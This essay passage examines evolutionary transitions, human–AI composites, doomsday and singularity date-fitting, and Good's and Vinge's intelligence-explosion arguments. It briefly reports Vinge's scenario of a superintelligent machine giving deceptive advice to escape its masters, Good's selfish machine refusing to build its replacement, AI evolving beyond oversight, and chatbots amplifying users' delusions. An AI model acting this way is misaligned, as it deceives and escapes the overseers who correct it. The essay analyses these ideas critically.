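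He presents these as grounds for doubt and admits that the point about overlapping groups rests on impressions, which a survey of people's connections could test. Some societies have also reproduced. Corinth founded Syracuse in the eighth century BC, and the daughter city inherited its dialect and cults. But Corinthians and Syracusans still had their own children and could move away. The city passed on a culture, which fits Szathmáry's cautious version better than the claim that people became parts of an organism.

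### New levels without a necessary next one

On this theory, Teilhard and Turchin were right that evolution has produced new levels by joining older units. Teilhard's idea of inheritance through teaching corresponds to language in Szathmáry's list of major transitions, but his complexity-consciousness has no role in the theory. Turchin's emphasis on control also has a counterpart, because a transition succeeds only if the higher level restrains evolution among its parts. But most of Turchin's sequence, from movement to thinking, is missing from the list because no independent units joined at those steps. Szathmáry treats the nervous system, a new evolving system that arose inside an existing individual, as an open problem.

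Past transitions do not imply that another must follow. Multicellular life arose more than twenty times, by Szathmáry's count, but became complex only in plants, animals and fungi, and most bacterial lineages never made such a transition. Okasha warns against assuming that every cooperative species is on its way to a transition, because an intermediate level of cooperation may be stable. He adds that the claim of an inherent tendency toward transitions is nearly untestable, since its defenders can attribute every failure to some opposing force.

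Recent accounts differ on how hard the past steps were. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) consider the genetic code and language, two of the items Okasha removes, the hardest steps. At each, a code had to arise together with the means of reading it, and they conjecture that few worlds with life get past both. They also discuss a rival account, in which no step was intrinsically improbable and the timing depended on when the Earth's environment became suitable. The rival account would make the past more predictable, but it would not show that anything must come after human society.

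Szathmáry is bolder about transitions already in progress. He says a population is "definitely on its way" to a transition if independently reproducing units join, benefit from being together and acquire a new form of inheritance. He also discusses a "transitometer", which would show whether a lineage was 20 or 90 per cent of the way there, and thinks it possible if transitions turn out to behave like phase transitions in physics. *Origins of evolutionary transitions* (Clarke, 2014) indirectly suggests what it could measure, because it defines a transition as a shift in the level at which inherited differences in reproductive success appear. A biologist could in principle track how much of that difference lies between groups rather than within them, but nobody has shown that this share jumps at a threshold.

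The Price equation also supports David Sloan Wilson's objection to Teilhard that a united humanity would have no rival group. With a single planetary group, the between-group covariance is zero. Only the within-group term remains, and in the example that term lowered the share of cooperators in both groups.

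## Could humans and AI become one evolutionary individual?

A united humanity would have no rivals, but many separate partnerships between people and AI systems could compete with one another. Paul Rainey argues that selection could act on such partnerships as wholes. He first made the case in 2023, developed it in 2025 with Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier, and revised it alone in 2026.

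Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, first argues that society is not turning into something like a beehive, because human societies don't leave daughter societies that resemble them, as hives do. When one society displaces another, he says, it is more like grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain. He imagines a regime that assigns people to groups, forbids them to change groups or have children with outsiders, and splits any group that meets a target while dissolving those that fail. Selection would act on the groups, but only while the regime enforced its rules, because individuals would gain by breaking them. The groups could do without the regime only if each had the equivalent of a queen bee and everyone else stayed childless, which he calls "truly horrific".

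According to *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, Andersson and Czárán hold that humans went through a transition more than half a million years ago, when tribes with their own cultures became higher-level units. Rainey instead considers a possible future transition that would join two different kinds of partners, humans and AI.

### Scaffolds for bacteria and for families

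Selection between groups cannot explain how groups first came to reproduce, because it cannot begin until they do. Rainey avoids this circularity with what he calls scaffolding, in which the environment supplies what the groups lack. In his example, bacteria in a pond form surface mats like those in his broth tubes, but can anchor them only to reeds. A single cell founds each mat. When a mat grows too heavy and sinks, a cell from another mat can drift over and start a new one on the empty reed. Successful mats therefore leave descendants that resemble them, even though the bacteria have no machinery for reproducing as a group.

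Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell built a scaffold in the laboratory. They put two strains of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green, into 60 small wells, where an even mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they kept 30 wells and used two samples of about 100 cells from each to start the next 60. When they chose the 30 at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the yellowest, the mixtures survived. Selecting among partnerships can therefore hold back selection within them. Rainey expects, based on mathematical models, that the partners would also become bound to each other, but the experiment does not show this.

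A law could do for people and AI what the experimenters did for the bacteria. Rainey imagines one that requires everyone to have a personal AI device, and parents to copy the contents of theirs, shaped by years of use, onto a device for each child. The child then gets its genes and its AI system from the same family, and selection can act on the pair. He points out that parents already hand down phones with their apps and subscriptions. He thinks copying from one parent would work best, by analogy with mitochondria, which usually come from the mother alone and would otherwise compete inside the child.

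Parents also hand down simple tools, such as hammers, to their children. Rainey accepts that any tool could in principle enter such a partnership, but he argues that a hammer barely responds to its owner, whereas an AI system learns from its user and changes what the user does next, so each can adapt to the other quickly. This also weakens his argument, because a system that can adapt to a new user within days is easy to replace.

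### Who would be the nucleus?

Rainey takes the complex cell as his model because its founding partners, an archaeon and a bacterium, were as different from each other as people and AI are. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) suggests that the two cells' relationship was loose at first and possibly hostile. In the human version, AI would act like the nucleus, coordinating memory, behaviour and decisions, while humans would act like the mitochondria, supplying bodies, energy and reproduction.

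The comparison has two weak points. First, Rainey and Hochberg acknowledge that the cell's partners were both independent lineages, while AI is a human product, like agriculture or language. Rainey now calls the AI case an autogenic transition, in which a lineage makes a component itself and later absorbs it into its reproduction. Second, he warns in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that the lineage that starts a transition need not end up in control. The warning is fair, but the cell is a doubtful example, because the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus and, if it was also the host that took in the bacterium, it kept control.

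Dependence on AI could deepen without anyone choosing it. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary of the joint paper, lists early signs, such as AI's influence on careers and the choice of partners, and people's reliance on it for memory and decisions. Suppose a doctor saves an hour a day by letting an AI system summarise her patients' records. When her colleagues do the same, the clinic books more patients, and soon none of them has time to read the full records.

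*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) models this process by comparing people who ask AI for suggestions with people who let it do most of the work. Letting AI do most of the work reduces the variety of ideas more, but it still spreads when selection acts on individuals. Asking for suggestions can win when groups compete and the boundaries between them are strong. This complicates Rainey's prediction that selection acting on humans and AI as a whole will make them more dependent on each other, because competition between groups in this model can favour people who keep doing the work themselves.

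### Testing an accounting firm

For Rainey, a human–AI composite is an evolutionary individual only if it varies, reproduces and passes on its organisation, so that selection acts on the composite. The global AI system that he and Hochberg described in 2025 fails this test because it does not replicate. Rainey says such a system could push human evolution towards a transition, but without offspring the composite is still largely not an evolutionary individual. He thinks better candidates are AI lineages that reproduce and form alliances with humans, and systems that children inherit.

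He also mentions businesses, which vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt explains that copying a firm is expensive because someone has to train the people and transfer the structure. If AI agents held the firm's knowledge, the owners could copy the agents and hire new staff to work with them. Schönfeldt presents this as a preliminary theoretical result. Rainey thanks Schönfeldt for ideas about business structures, so their agreement is not independent support.

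An accounting firm might have twenty employees and one AI system that stores the client files, assigns the work, trains recruits and recommends whom to hire.

| Requirement | The firm now | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Present if the system learns from the firm's own work | The firm keeps what its system has learned |
| Reproduction | A branch run from head office is only growth | A copy starts a separate firm that can outlive its parent and found others |
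| Inheritance | Manuals and the habits of staff who transfer | The copied system carries over routines, training and hiring criteria |
| Selection on the whole | Profitable firms mostly get bigger | Firms that work better found more firms |
| Parts that stay | Staff can resign and the supplier can withdraw the system | Each does much worse without this particular partner |

Breeders have a formula that would put a number on the inheritance:

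R = h²S

S is the difference between firms that start daughter firms and the average firm, h² is the share of that difference the daughters keep, and R is the resulting change in the next generation. Suppose AI makes 60 per cent of decisions in the average firm and 70 per cent in the firms that reproduce, so S is 10 points. If the daughters keep half the difference, they average 65 per cent, so R is 5 points. If the software supplier resets every new system to the same standard, h² is zero and the daughters average 60 per cent again, however strong the competition among their parents.

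Restaurant franchises already copy their manuals, training and layouts to new locations with newly hired staff. AI might make such copying cheaper and more exact, but decades of franchising have not made the staff parts of an organism.

The last row of the table is the hardest to satisfy. An accountant who can no longer prepare accounts unaided depends on AI, but a rival firm's system may work just as well for her, whereas a mitochondrion has no alternative to its host cell. She can also have children without the firm. Rainey expects such businesses to select, train and keep people who comply with the system's routines, which would change who works there without changing what humans inherit. The firm could therefore become an evolving unit while its employees remained independent individuals, since they would not meet West and colleagues' condition that members reproduce only as parts of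 the group.

### Copies, updates and slow generations

Companies decide when to copy an AI model and when to retire it, which seems to leave little room for natural selection. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, point out that an operator can pause, reset or restart an artificial system without any loss to the system. But wheat also depends on farmers to sow it, and it has evolved under their care. Rainey's argument requires only a reliable rule for passing on what a system has learned with a particular parent, and that record could in principle move to a new model. The objection becomes stronger if one company decides what every family's record may contain, because the families' systems may then hardly differ.

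People can also have children without AI. Rainey grants that at the start only the device depends on its partner, and he expects selection to make the dependence mutual. That would be slow. Suppose a tenth of families have an inherited system that gives them 1 per cent more surviving children than other families, and every child keeps the family type. The ratio of these families to the rest grows by a factor of 1.01 per generation, so the time they need to reach nine-tenths is

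ln 81 / ln 1.01 ≈ 442 generations

At 25 years a generation, that is about 11,000 years. An advantage of 10 per cent would still take about 46 generations, or 1,150 years. Rainey calls these transitions "imminently realizable". That is believable for the inheritance rule, which a parliament could pass in a year, but not for dependence that has to evolve over human generations.

Firms that founded daughter firms every two years could go through 46 generations in 92 years, but they would also copy one another. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) notes that institutional knowledge passes between organisations as well as from one generation to the next. If every firm adopts the best method within a month, the differences between firms disappear before selection can act on them. Bacteria also swap genes and still evolve as lineages, so copying between firms need not rule out the proposal. Trade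 secrets and systems trained on private records would help keep firms distinct.

### Something else may be evolving

Solé, Hochberg and their colleagues compare the present relationship between people and language models to Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit changes acquired during life. Users adjust to the models, and developers feed the users' new habits back into the models through training. The group thinks the relationship could become Darwinian if AI systems gained real agency and evolved on their own, but even then humans and AI would need ways to align their interests and suppress conflict to form a stable individual. Tight coupling can also be a malfunction. The group uses "humanbot" for cases such as an isolated person attached to a chatbot that constantly approves, where the exchange amplifies delusions instead of correcting them.

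They also look at memes, the phrases, stories and instructions that spread between people and models. Let x be a meme's share of all new text, N the rate at which people and models produce text, and E the exposure that a person or model retains. Then

dE/dt = α(Nx − E)

where α is the speed of forgetting, which they assume is higher for people. If a slogan stops circulating, x is zero and E shrinks as e^(−αt). With an α of 0.5 a year for people and 0.05 for models (invented figures), people keep 14 per cent of their exposure after four years and models keep 82 per cent. A model could then bring back a slogan that its users had mostly forgotten. Solé and colleagues only outline this framework and do not fit it to data. They allow that human–AI pairs might eventually become units of selection, but a meme can spread without benefiting either member of a pair.

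Even a composite that passed Rainey's test might have no mind of its own. The accounting firm could found a hundred daughter firms without bringing Teilhard's shared consciousness any closer. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026), a direct response to Rainey and Hochberg, separates evolutionary individuals from cognitive ones. A driver may be lost without a navigation system, but the system is still an external aid. Shi reserves the highest of five levels of integration, which nobody has demonstrated, for a person and an AI system that maintain and revise memories of events together, in ways that affect planning, feeling and judgement.

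### Losing autonomy without a superintelligence

Rainey's proposal does not require AI to reach any particular level of ability. The inherited system could be worse than its owner at most tasks, as long as people who had it left more descendants than people who did not. A nucleus controls a cell without thinking, whereas forecasts of superintelligence are usually about the danger of a machine that can outthink humans. If selection acted on the human and the AI as a unit, it would favour whichever part coordinated the whole best, regardless of who had built it.

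Hochberg says in the institute's summary that such a change would be neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening, because earlier transitions reduced the parts' autonomy but produced more complex and stable forms of life. But stability benefits the whole, and a person could reasonably refuse to become a dependent part like a mitochondrion, however well supplied. Rainey's horror at the human beehive comes from the same concern for the parts.

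Neither Rainey nor Hochberg claims that the transition will happen. Rainey calls his analysis speculative, and the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) presents it as a way to recognise a transition, not to predict one. It also announces a workshop on the subject in Plön, Germany, in November 2026. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg find it hard to say whether the result would be adaptive, and they want people to steer towards cooperation with AI while keeping human agency.

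The institute's 2025 summary says the outcome will depend less on the technology than on how governments and institutions manage it. It also warns that AI could become uncontrollable if it evolves by Darwinian rules. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a similar scenario, in which AI variants compete and spread with little oversight and the ones that spread best win. Limits on self-copying would address that danger.

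For inherited systems, Rainey worries most about states and political or religious groups altering what parents pass on to their children. The compulsory inheritance in his thought experiment would give them the means to do this, so a government that wanted to avoid the transition could start by keeping inheritance voluntary and letting children begin with an empty device. The choice is harder with firms, because a right to move one's records to another AI system would help an employee leave, but the same portable formats would make it easier for the firm to copy itself.

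## Attempts to date the transition

Rainey gives no date for a transition between humans and AI. Teilhard allowed humanity perhaps several million years, and in 2013 Heylighen expected his global brain within a few decades. Other writers have tried to calculate a date from world population or from lists of turning points in the history of life. Most of these calculations depend on hyperbolic growth.

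### Growth with a deadline

Exponential growth never becomes infinite. The growth per head, r, stays the same whatever the population size, N, so dN/dt = rN. A population of 1 million that grows by 1 per cent a year reaches 2 million after about 70 years and 4 million after about 140.

Growth is hyperbolic when the growth per head itself rises in proportion to the population:

dN/dt = kN²

It helps to look at 1/N instead of N. Its rate of change is −(1/N²) × dN/dt, which equals −k. So 1/N falls by the same amount every year and must reach zero on a definite date, t*. That gives 1/N = k(t* − t), or

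N = 1/(k(t* − t))

If the same million people start out growing at 1 per cent a year but grow hyperbolically, t* is 100 years away. They number 2 million after 50 years, 4 million after 75 and 8 million after 87.5, because each doubling takes half the remaining time. With exponential growth, they would number only 2.7 million after 100 years.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that humans are different because they can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity as a whole plays against nature like a single player. A larger population would then live better and grow faster per head. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the formula

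N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola, and the estimates typically differed from it by about 7 per cent. Counting 0.87 of a year into 2026 gives 13 November, a Friday. Naming the day was a joke, since the date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

The paper has other jokes. Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. The formula also puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before any astronomer's date for the origin of the universe. In its forecast, our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death" rather than starve. The paper's serious proposal was a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat-like control that would keep the population steady by reducing the average family to just over two children.

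The formula gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, when there were about 3 billion. The table compares its figures for later years with approximate United Nations estimates. The formula requires a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left.

| Year | Population by formula | Actual population | Growth by formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.7% a year | 2.1% a year |
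| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% | 0.9% |

This explains why accounts differ on when the forecast failed. The Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev, who models history mathematically, dates the break to the early 1970s, and growth fell below the rate the formula required during that decade. But the population was ahead of the formula by then, so the total took longer to fall behind. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms found the total still ahead in 1994. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) dates its fall behind the formula to about 1993.

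Von Foerster and his colleagues were right that a larger population with better technology could grow faster, but only for a time. Medicine and farming kept more children alive, and then parents began to have fewer, partly because of schooling, contraception and city life. The birth rate is now slightly under half of what it was in 1960. Families have shrunk much as the peoplo-stat required, without a world authority to run one, although some governments, above all China's, applied heavy pressure. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) reported when the day came that growth had not continued to accelerate.

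### Countdowns made from milestones

Several writers tried to date new levels of organisation by listing the great events in the history of life and measuring the intervals between them, since population figures don't show when such levels emerge.

Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" charts in *The Singularity Is Near* plot how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. In two of them, both axes are logarithmic and the points lie close to a straight line. One of the charts uses a list by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, which runs from the origin of the Milky Way through the first flowering plants and the wheel to the internet. Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, 2045, comes from projections of computing power.

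Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, drew on thirteen sets of milestones. He reasoned that an event is important if it adds a lot of complexity or if a long time passes before the next one. If all the events on a list are equally important, the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the gap that follows it, so an event followed by a gap of 50 years adds twice as much complexity as one followed by a gap of 100.

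Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, compiled his own list of crises and revolutions in the biosphere at about the same time, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. He found that each phase was shorter than the previous one by a roughly constant factor. Slides by Korotayev (2017), in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, give the factor as 2.67. Phases that shrink in this way can be infinite in number and still fit into a limited time. After a phase of 100 years, the later ones last

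100/2.67 + 100/2.67² + 100/2.67³ + … = 37.5 + 14.0 + 5.3 + … = 100/(2.67 − 1) ≈ 60 years

so the whole infinite series is over 60 years after the first phase ends. Panov calculated that his own series would end in 2004.

Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, fitted hyperbolas to both lists. He calculated the rate y, in milestones per year, by dividing 1 by each gap, and chose the singular date that gave the closest fit:

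- Modis's list, as Kurzweil used it: y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003, with R² = 0.9989
- Panov's list: y = 1.886 / (2027 − t)^1.01, with R² = 0.9991

R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit. An exponential curve reached only 0.28 on Modis's list, which counts against Kurzweil's usual description of the acceleration as exponential. Both formulas put the number of milestones per year close to 2 divided by the years left before the singular date, which gives about one per century 200 years before that date and one per millennium 2,000 years before it. The rate grows in proportion to its own square, as population did in von Foerster's formula.

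Korotayev had serious doubts about the choice and dating of the milestones until he saw how well the curves agreed. Panov and Modis worked without knowing of each other and, in their early papers, used none of the same sources. For the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match. Korotayev concludes that the evolution of complexity on Earth follows a simple law.

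### Why different lists give the same curve

The agreement could also arise because people list recent events in more detail. Suppose a woman lists turning points in her life from 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years ago. The first gap is 16 years, half of 32, and the next is 8, half of 16. The rate of turning points is therefore always 2 divided by the time before the present, which is Korotayev's formula with today as the singular date. The pattern comes from her including more detail about recent years, and doesn't mean that her life is about to accelerate without limit.

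People who list the planet's milestones may also leave out more of the distant past. Modis lists five in the last 540 years but none between the origin of life, 4 billion years ago, and the first complex cells 2 billion years later. Microbes certainly changed in that time, but they left few traces, and most readers could not name any of the changes. If two compilers both omit more of the distant past, their lists will give similar curves even when they choose different events. The agreement that impressed Korotayev is therefore weak evidence for a law.

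Some of the acceleration is real. Our ancestors made much the same stone hand axes for hundreds of thousands of years, and no choice of milestones could make that period as eventful as the nineteenth century. But the real acceleration is hard to separate from the effect of choosing milestones from a present-day perspective. Modis tried to reduce the subjectivity by checking his choices with Nobel laureates and other scientists, but they shared that perspective.

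The high R² values are less impressive than they look because the scales are logarithmic. Modis's milestones cover about eight powers of ten, and getting a date wrong by a factor of two moves a point by only 0.3 of one power. Modis's earlier list, which Kurzweil used, puts the first *Homo sapiens* 555,000 years ago and the control of fire 325,000 years ago. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) moves fire back to 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* forward to 300,000, which reverses their order. He still gets a good fit, with a different curve and an R² of 0.980.

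The singular date is much more sensitive to the data than the fit is. In Korotayev's formula for Modis's list, each gap implies a date equal to the year the gap began plus 2.054 times its length. The gap from the Renaissance to the Industrial Revolution gives 2106, and the next three give 2032, 2003 and 2042. The best-fit date of 2029 doesn't show this spread. Panov's list also gave different dates by different methods, 2004 by his own and 2027 by Korotayev's.

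Other lists give different dates. In *Exploring the Human History*, Grinchenko (2024) names Turchin among the pioneers of such models and uses a factor of about 15 instead of 2.67. His first stage begins 28.2 million years ago with the first apes, and later ones begin with printing in 1446, computers in 1946 and networks in 1979. The series converges on 1981, so he has one new kind of human appearing in 1979 and another in 1981. A second version of Henry Adams's 1909 calculation put the limit of thought at 2025 instead of 1921.

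Extrapolating the law backward also causes a problem. Panov's first phase, from the origin of life to the oxygen crisis, lasted about 2.5 billion years, so the chemical evolution that preceded life should have taken 2.67 times as long, or 6.7 billion years, which is more than the age of the Earth. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, estimates 5 to 7 billion years and keeps the law by proposing that life originated in the wider galaxy. The same result could also be a reason to doubt the law.

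Even with a perfect date, it would be unclear what kind of event was being dated, because the lists mix events as different as the death of the dinosaurs, the fall of Rome and the invention of zero. Only a few of Modis's early entries, such as complex cells and multicellular life, are major transitions in Szathmáry's sense. A list restricted to major transitions would have about seven points spread over nearly 4 billion years, too few to predict the year of the next one.

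### The end of a trend

A formula that becomes infinite at some date must fail before that date, because the number of births or inventions in a year is always finite. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, nevertheless treats the extrapolation as a forecast of a decisive turning point near the middle of this century. Korotayev objects that Panov's calculation gave 2004, not mid-century, and that Panov later studied the slowing of scientific and technological growth.

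Korotayev interprets the singular date as a sign of an inflection, after which change continues but at a falling rate. Population followed an almost identical curve but departed from it decades before that date, and he thinks the pace of evolution has already begun to slow too. He quotes the researcher David LePoire, who attributes the slowdown to more expensive energy, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics and the cost of protecting the environment. This is a better use of the mathematics than Nazaretyan's, but the formula shows only that hyperbolic acceleration must stop, not that the rate of change will then fall. The rate could also stay constant or keep rising exponentially, and only evidence about its causes can settle which will happen.

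Modis has forecast a slowdown since 2002. He fitted his data with both an exponential curve and a logistic one, which rises like an exponential at first but levels off at a ceiling. The early data aren't enough to tell the two apart. For example, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 might pass through 1.8, 4.7 and 11.9 where the exponential passes through 1.8, 5.0 and 13.5, but later reach only 50 when the exponential reaches 100. Modis chose the logistic partly for how well it fit and partly on common sense, and concluded that complexity was already growing as fast as it ever would.

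About twenty years later, Modis updated *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* and compared the two forecasts with events. The exponential implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he found that none had appeared, while the logistic put the next one at about 2033. This is a real test, but Modis himself decided what counted as a milestone. Someone else might have counted the smartphone or the gene-editing method that biologists introduced in 2012.

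In the 2026 paper, Modis adds a milestone combining AI, big data and social media, and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than the logistic had predicted. His new curve peaks at about that date. It puts the next milestone around 2050, and the same equation implies further gaps of roughly 35 and 57 years. The position of the peak depends heavily on the date chosen for AI, which sets the last gap in the data at 28 years. Social media was in wide use long before 2023. If Modis had chosen 2012, when neural networks made a breakthrough in recognising images, the last gap would be 17 years and the data would show much less sign of slowing.

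One of his two reasons for expecting a decline is an analogy with cream mixing into coffee. The pattern is simple at the start, intricate halfway through and simple again at the end, and he thinks society's complexity may rise and fall in the same way. But nothing is added to the coffee while it mixes, whereas the Earth keeps receiving energy from the Sun, so society's complexity need not fall.

His other reason is that, by his fit, the yearly increase in world population peaked in 1997, about 25 years before the peak in complexity. That is roughly how long a newborn needs to grow up and start contributing. Modis grants that this does not prove a causal link. The argument also rests on the assumption that only people invent things. If machines could do research, the number of researchers could keep growing while births fell, and something like the feedback in von Foerster's formula could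 start again without a growing population.

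## The intelligence explosion compared with the older ideas

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that machines would take over invention from people and then do it far faster. He did not appeal to evolution, and his argument is much shorter than Teilhard's or Turchin's.

### Good's argument

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. His reasoning then has four steps:

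1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine will therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines will design better ones still, and will leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the definition, but the fourth needs a further premise about how difficulty grows. Suppose the first machine takes two years to design a successor that works twice as fast, and each later machine doubles the speed again. If every design is equally hard, the designs take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the infinite series takes four years in total. If each design is twice as hard as the one before, every step takes two years, which is ordinary exponential growth. If each is three times as hard, the steps take 2, 3 and 4.5 years, and progress slows. Good says the explosion would "unquestionably"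 happen, but he gives no estimate of how much harder each design would be.

The computer scientist B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because human brains were easier to make in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably reach ultraintelligence for double the cost. Good (1962) made a similar argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that an engineer who could match the latent intelligence of a small lizard could match a baby's for many times the money, and a baby Newton's for slightly more. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it for a better design. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

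In a note to the 1962 essay, he considered the best objection to his view, which is that a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organise, just as some businesses and countries are too large to run well. He thought it more likely than not that machines had no such size limit, but he had no evidence either way.

None of the four steps requires separate things to join together. One machine would be enough, and Good says it could improve itself by acquiring new equipment. He did expect machines to link up eventually. If America and Russia each built one, he wrote, the two would presumably meet at a summit conference and decide to become a single machine, which might lead to world government. But in his account the explosion has already begun by then, and the machines connect because it is economical.

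Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He valued it at a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose worth someone had estimated at £100 billion, but added that the machine's value might be negative. Six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had written that the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

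### Vinge's four routes

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes Good's argument and says that it captures the essence of the runaway. He then gives four ways in which technology might produce greater than human intelligence:

- computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as one superhuman entity
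- the connection between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman
- biologists might improve the human brain

Only the first is Good's idea. The second is close to Teilhard's noosphere and to Heylighen's global brain, and Vinge thought the internet might reach the Singularity first. He had little evidence for this beyond his belief that the computer systems of the day would have collapsed under their own complexity if administrators hadn't helped one another on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Usenet is a good example of many people solving problems that none of them could solve alone, but Vinge doesn't explain how a network would come to have a mind.

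He is more specific about why progress would speed up. Animals mostly adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, he says, because each variation has to be tried out in the world. Humans can test ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster, and machines would be faster still. Turchin had made nearly the same point with his table of moves.

Vinge also described what would happen if he was wrong, which few writers on transitions do. A minority at a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons compute much more than most people believed, in which case the hardware of the time might have fallen short of a brain by ten orders of magnitude. Improvement in computers would then level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design of such complicated machines, and the Singularity would never happen. He said he would be surprised if it came before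 2005 or after 2030.

Neither Good nor Vinge cites Teilhard or Turchin. Good's list of more than a hundred references includes von Foerster only as the editor of a book, and Turchin's book didn't appear until twelve years later. Good's 1962 essay appeared in a collection he edited with the biologist Maynard Smith and another colleague, but the essay doesn't draw on evolutionary transitions. One of Vinge's thirty sources, Barrow and Tipler's book, discusses Teilhard, but Vinge cites it on how long a mind could live. Vinge's older ideas about joining came from the biologist Lynn Margulis, who held that organisms living together drive much of evolution. He cites her as a precedent for humans merging with machines.

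### Successors instead of parts

| | What joins | Where control sits | Are humans still parts? | Does it need a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teilhard's noosphere | Human minds | In no one mind, though Omega attracts them all | Yes | Yes, Omega |
| Turchin's metasystem transition | Several similar systems | In a new system above them | Yes, if they join the super-being | No, trial and error is enough |
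| Good's explosion | Nothing | With people, if the machine is docile | No | Only a reason to build the next machine |
| Vinge's waking network | Computers and their users | Vinge does not say | Yes | No |

In Turchin's theory, the old systems keep working inside the new one, as reflexes do in an animal that can learn. In Good's, each machine makes the one before it obsolete, so there is no larger whole for anyone to be part of.

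An intelligence explosion may not be a metasystem transition. When a machine replaces engineers in designing machines, the activity at the top is still design, only faster. Turchin's formula requires a new activity that controls the old one, such as a program that decides which lines of research other design programs follow. An explosion could include such a step, but Good's argument doesn't depend on it. A metasystem transition can also happen without an explosion. Glück's compiler generators, for example, gained a new level of control and then merely copied themselves.

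The direction of control also differs. Turchin's new level controls the units below it, while Good wants people to control machines more intelligent than they are. Vinge thought this hopeless. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One of their days would last about 2,700 years for the prisoner, long enough to devise helpful-sounding advice that led to an escape. The example assumes that the masters act on the advice, so it is a weaker argument against masters who rarely ask for any. But a machine that nobody consults is useless, and Vinge expected competitors to loosen the restrictions on theirs.

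The question of goals is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Good noticed that a selfish machine might refuse to design its replacement, as one did in a science fiction story, and answered that it could enlarge itself instead. Either way, something has to want the improvement. Vinge finds the motive in human rivalry. He says every advance in automation brings such large military and economic advantages that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got it first. Rivalry drives the process in Vinge's account, as radial energy does in Teilhard's, but Vinge is making an ordinary claim about incentives, which would be false if governments could verify one another's restraint.

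### What the companies reported in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published evidence that AI was already speeding up the development of AI. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, says that systems able to design their own successors do not yet exist and are not inevitable, but could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for.

The most quoted figures concern code. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warn that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that a new model let them produce about four times as much, and the company thinks the true figure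 was lower.

Another test comes closer to Good's third step. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting program is, so this result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its commercial models 52 times faster.

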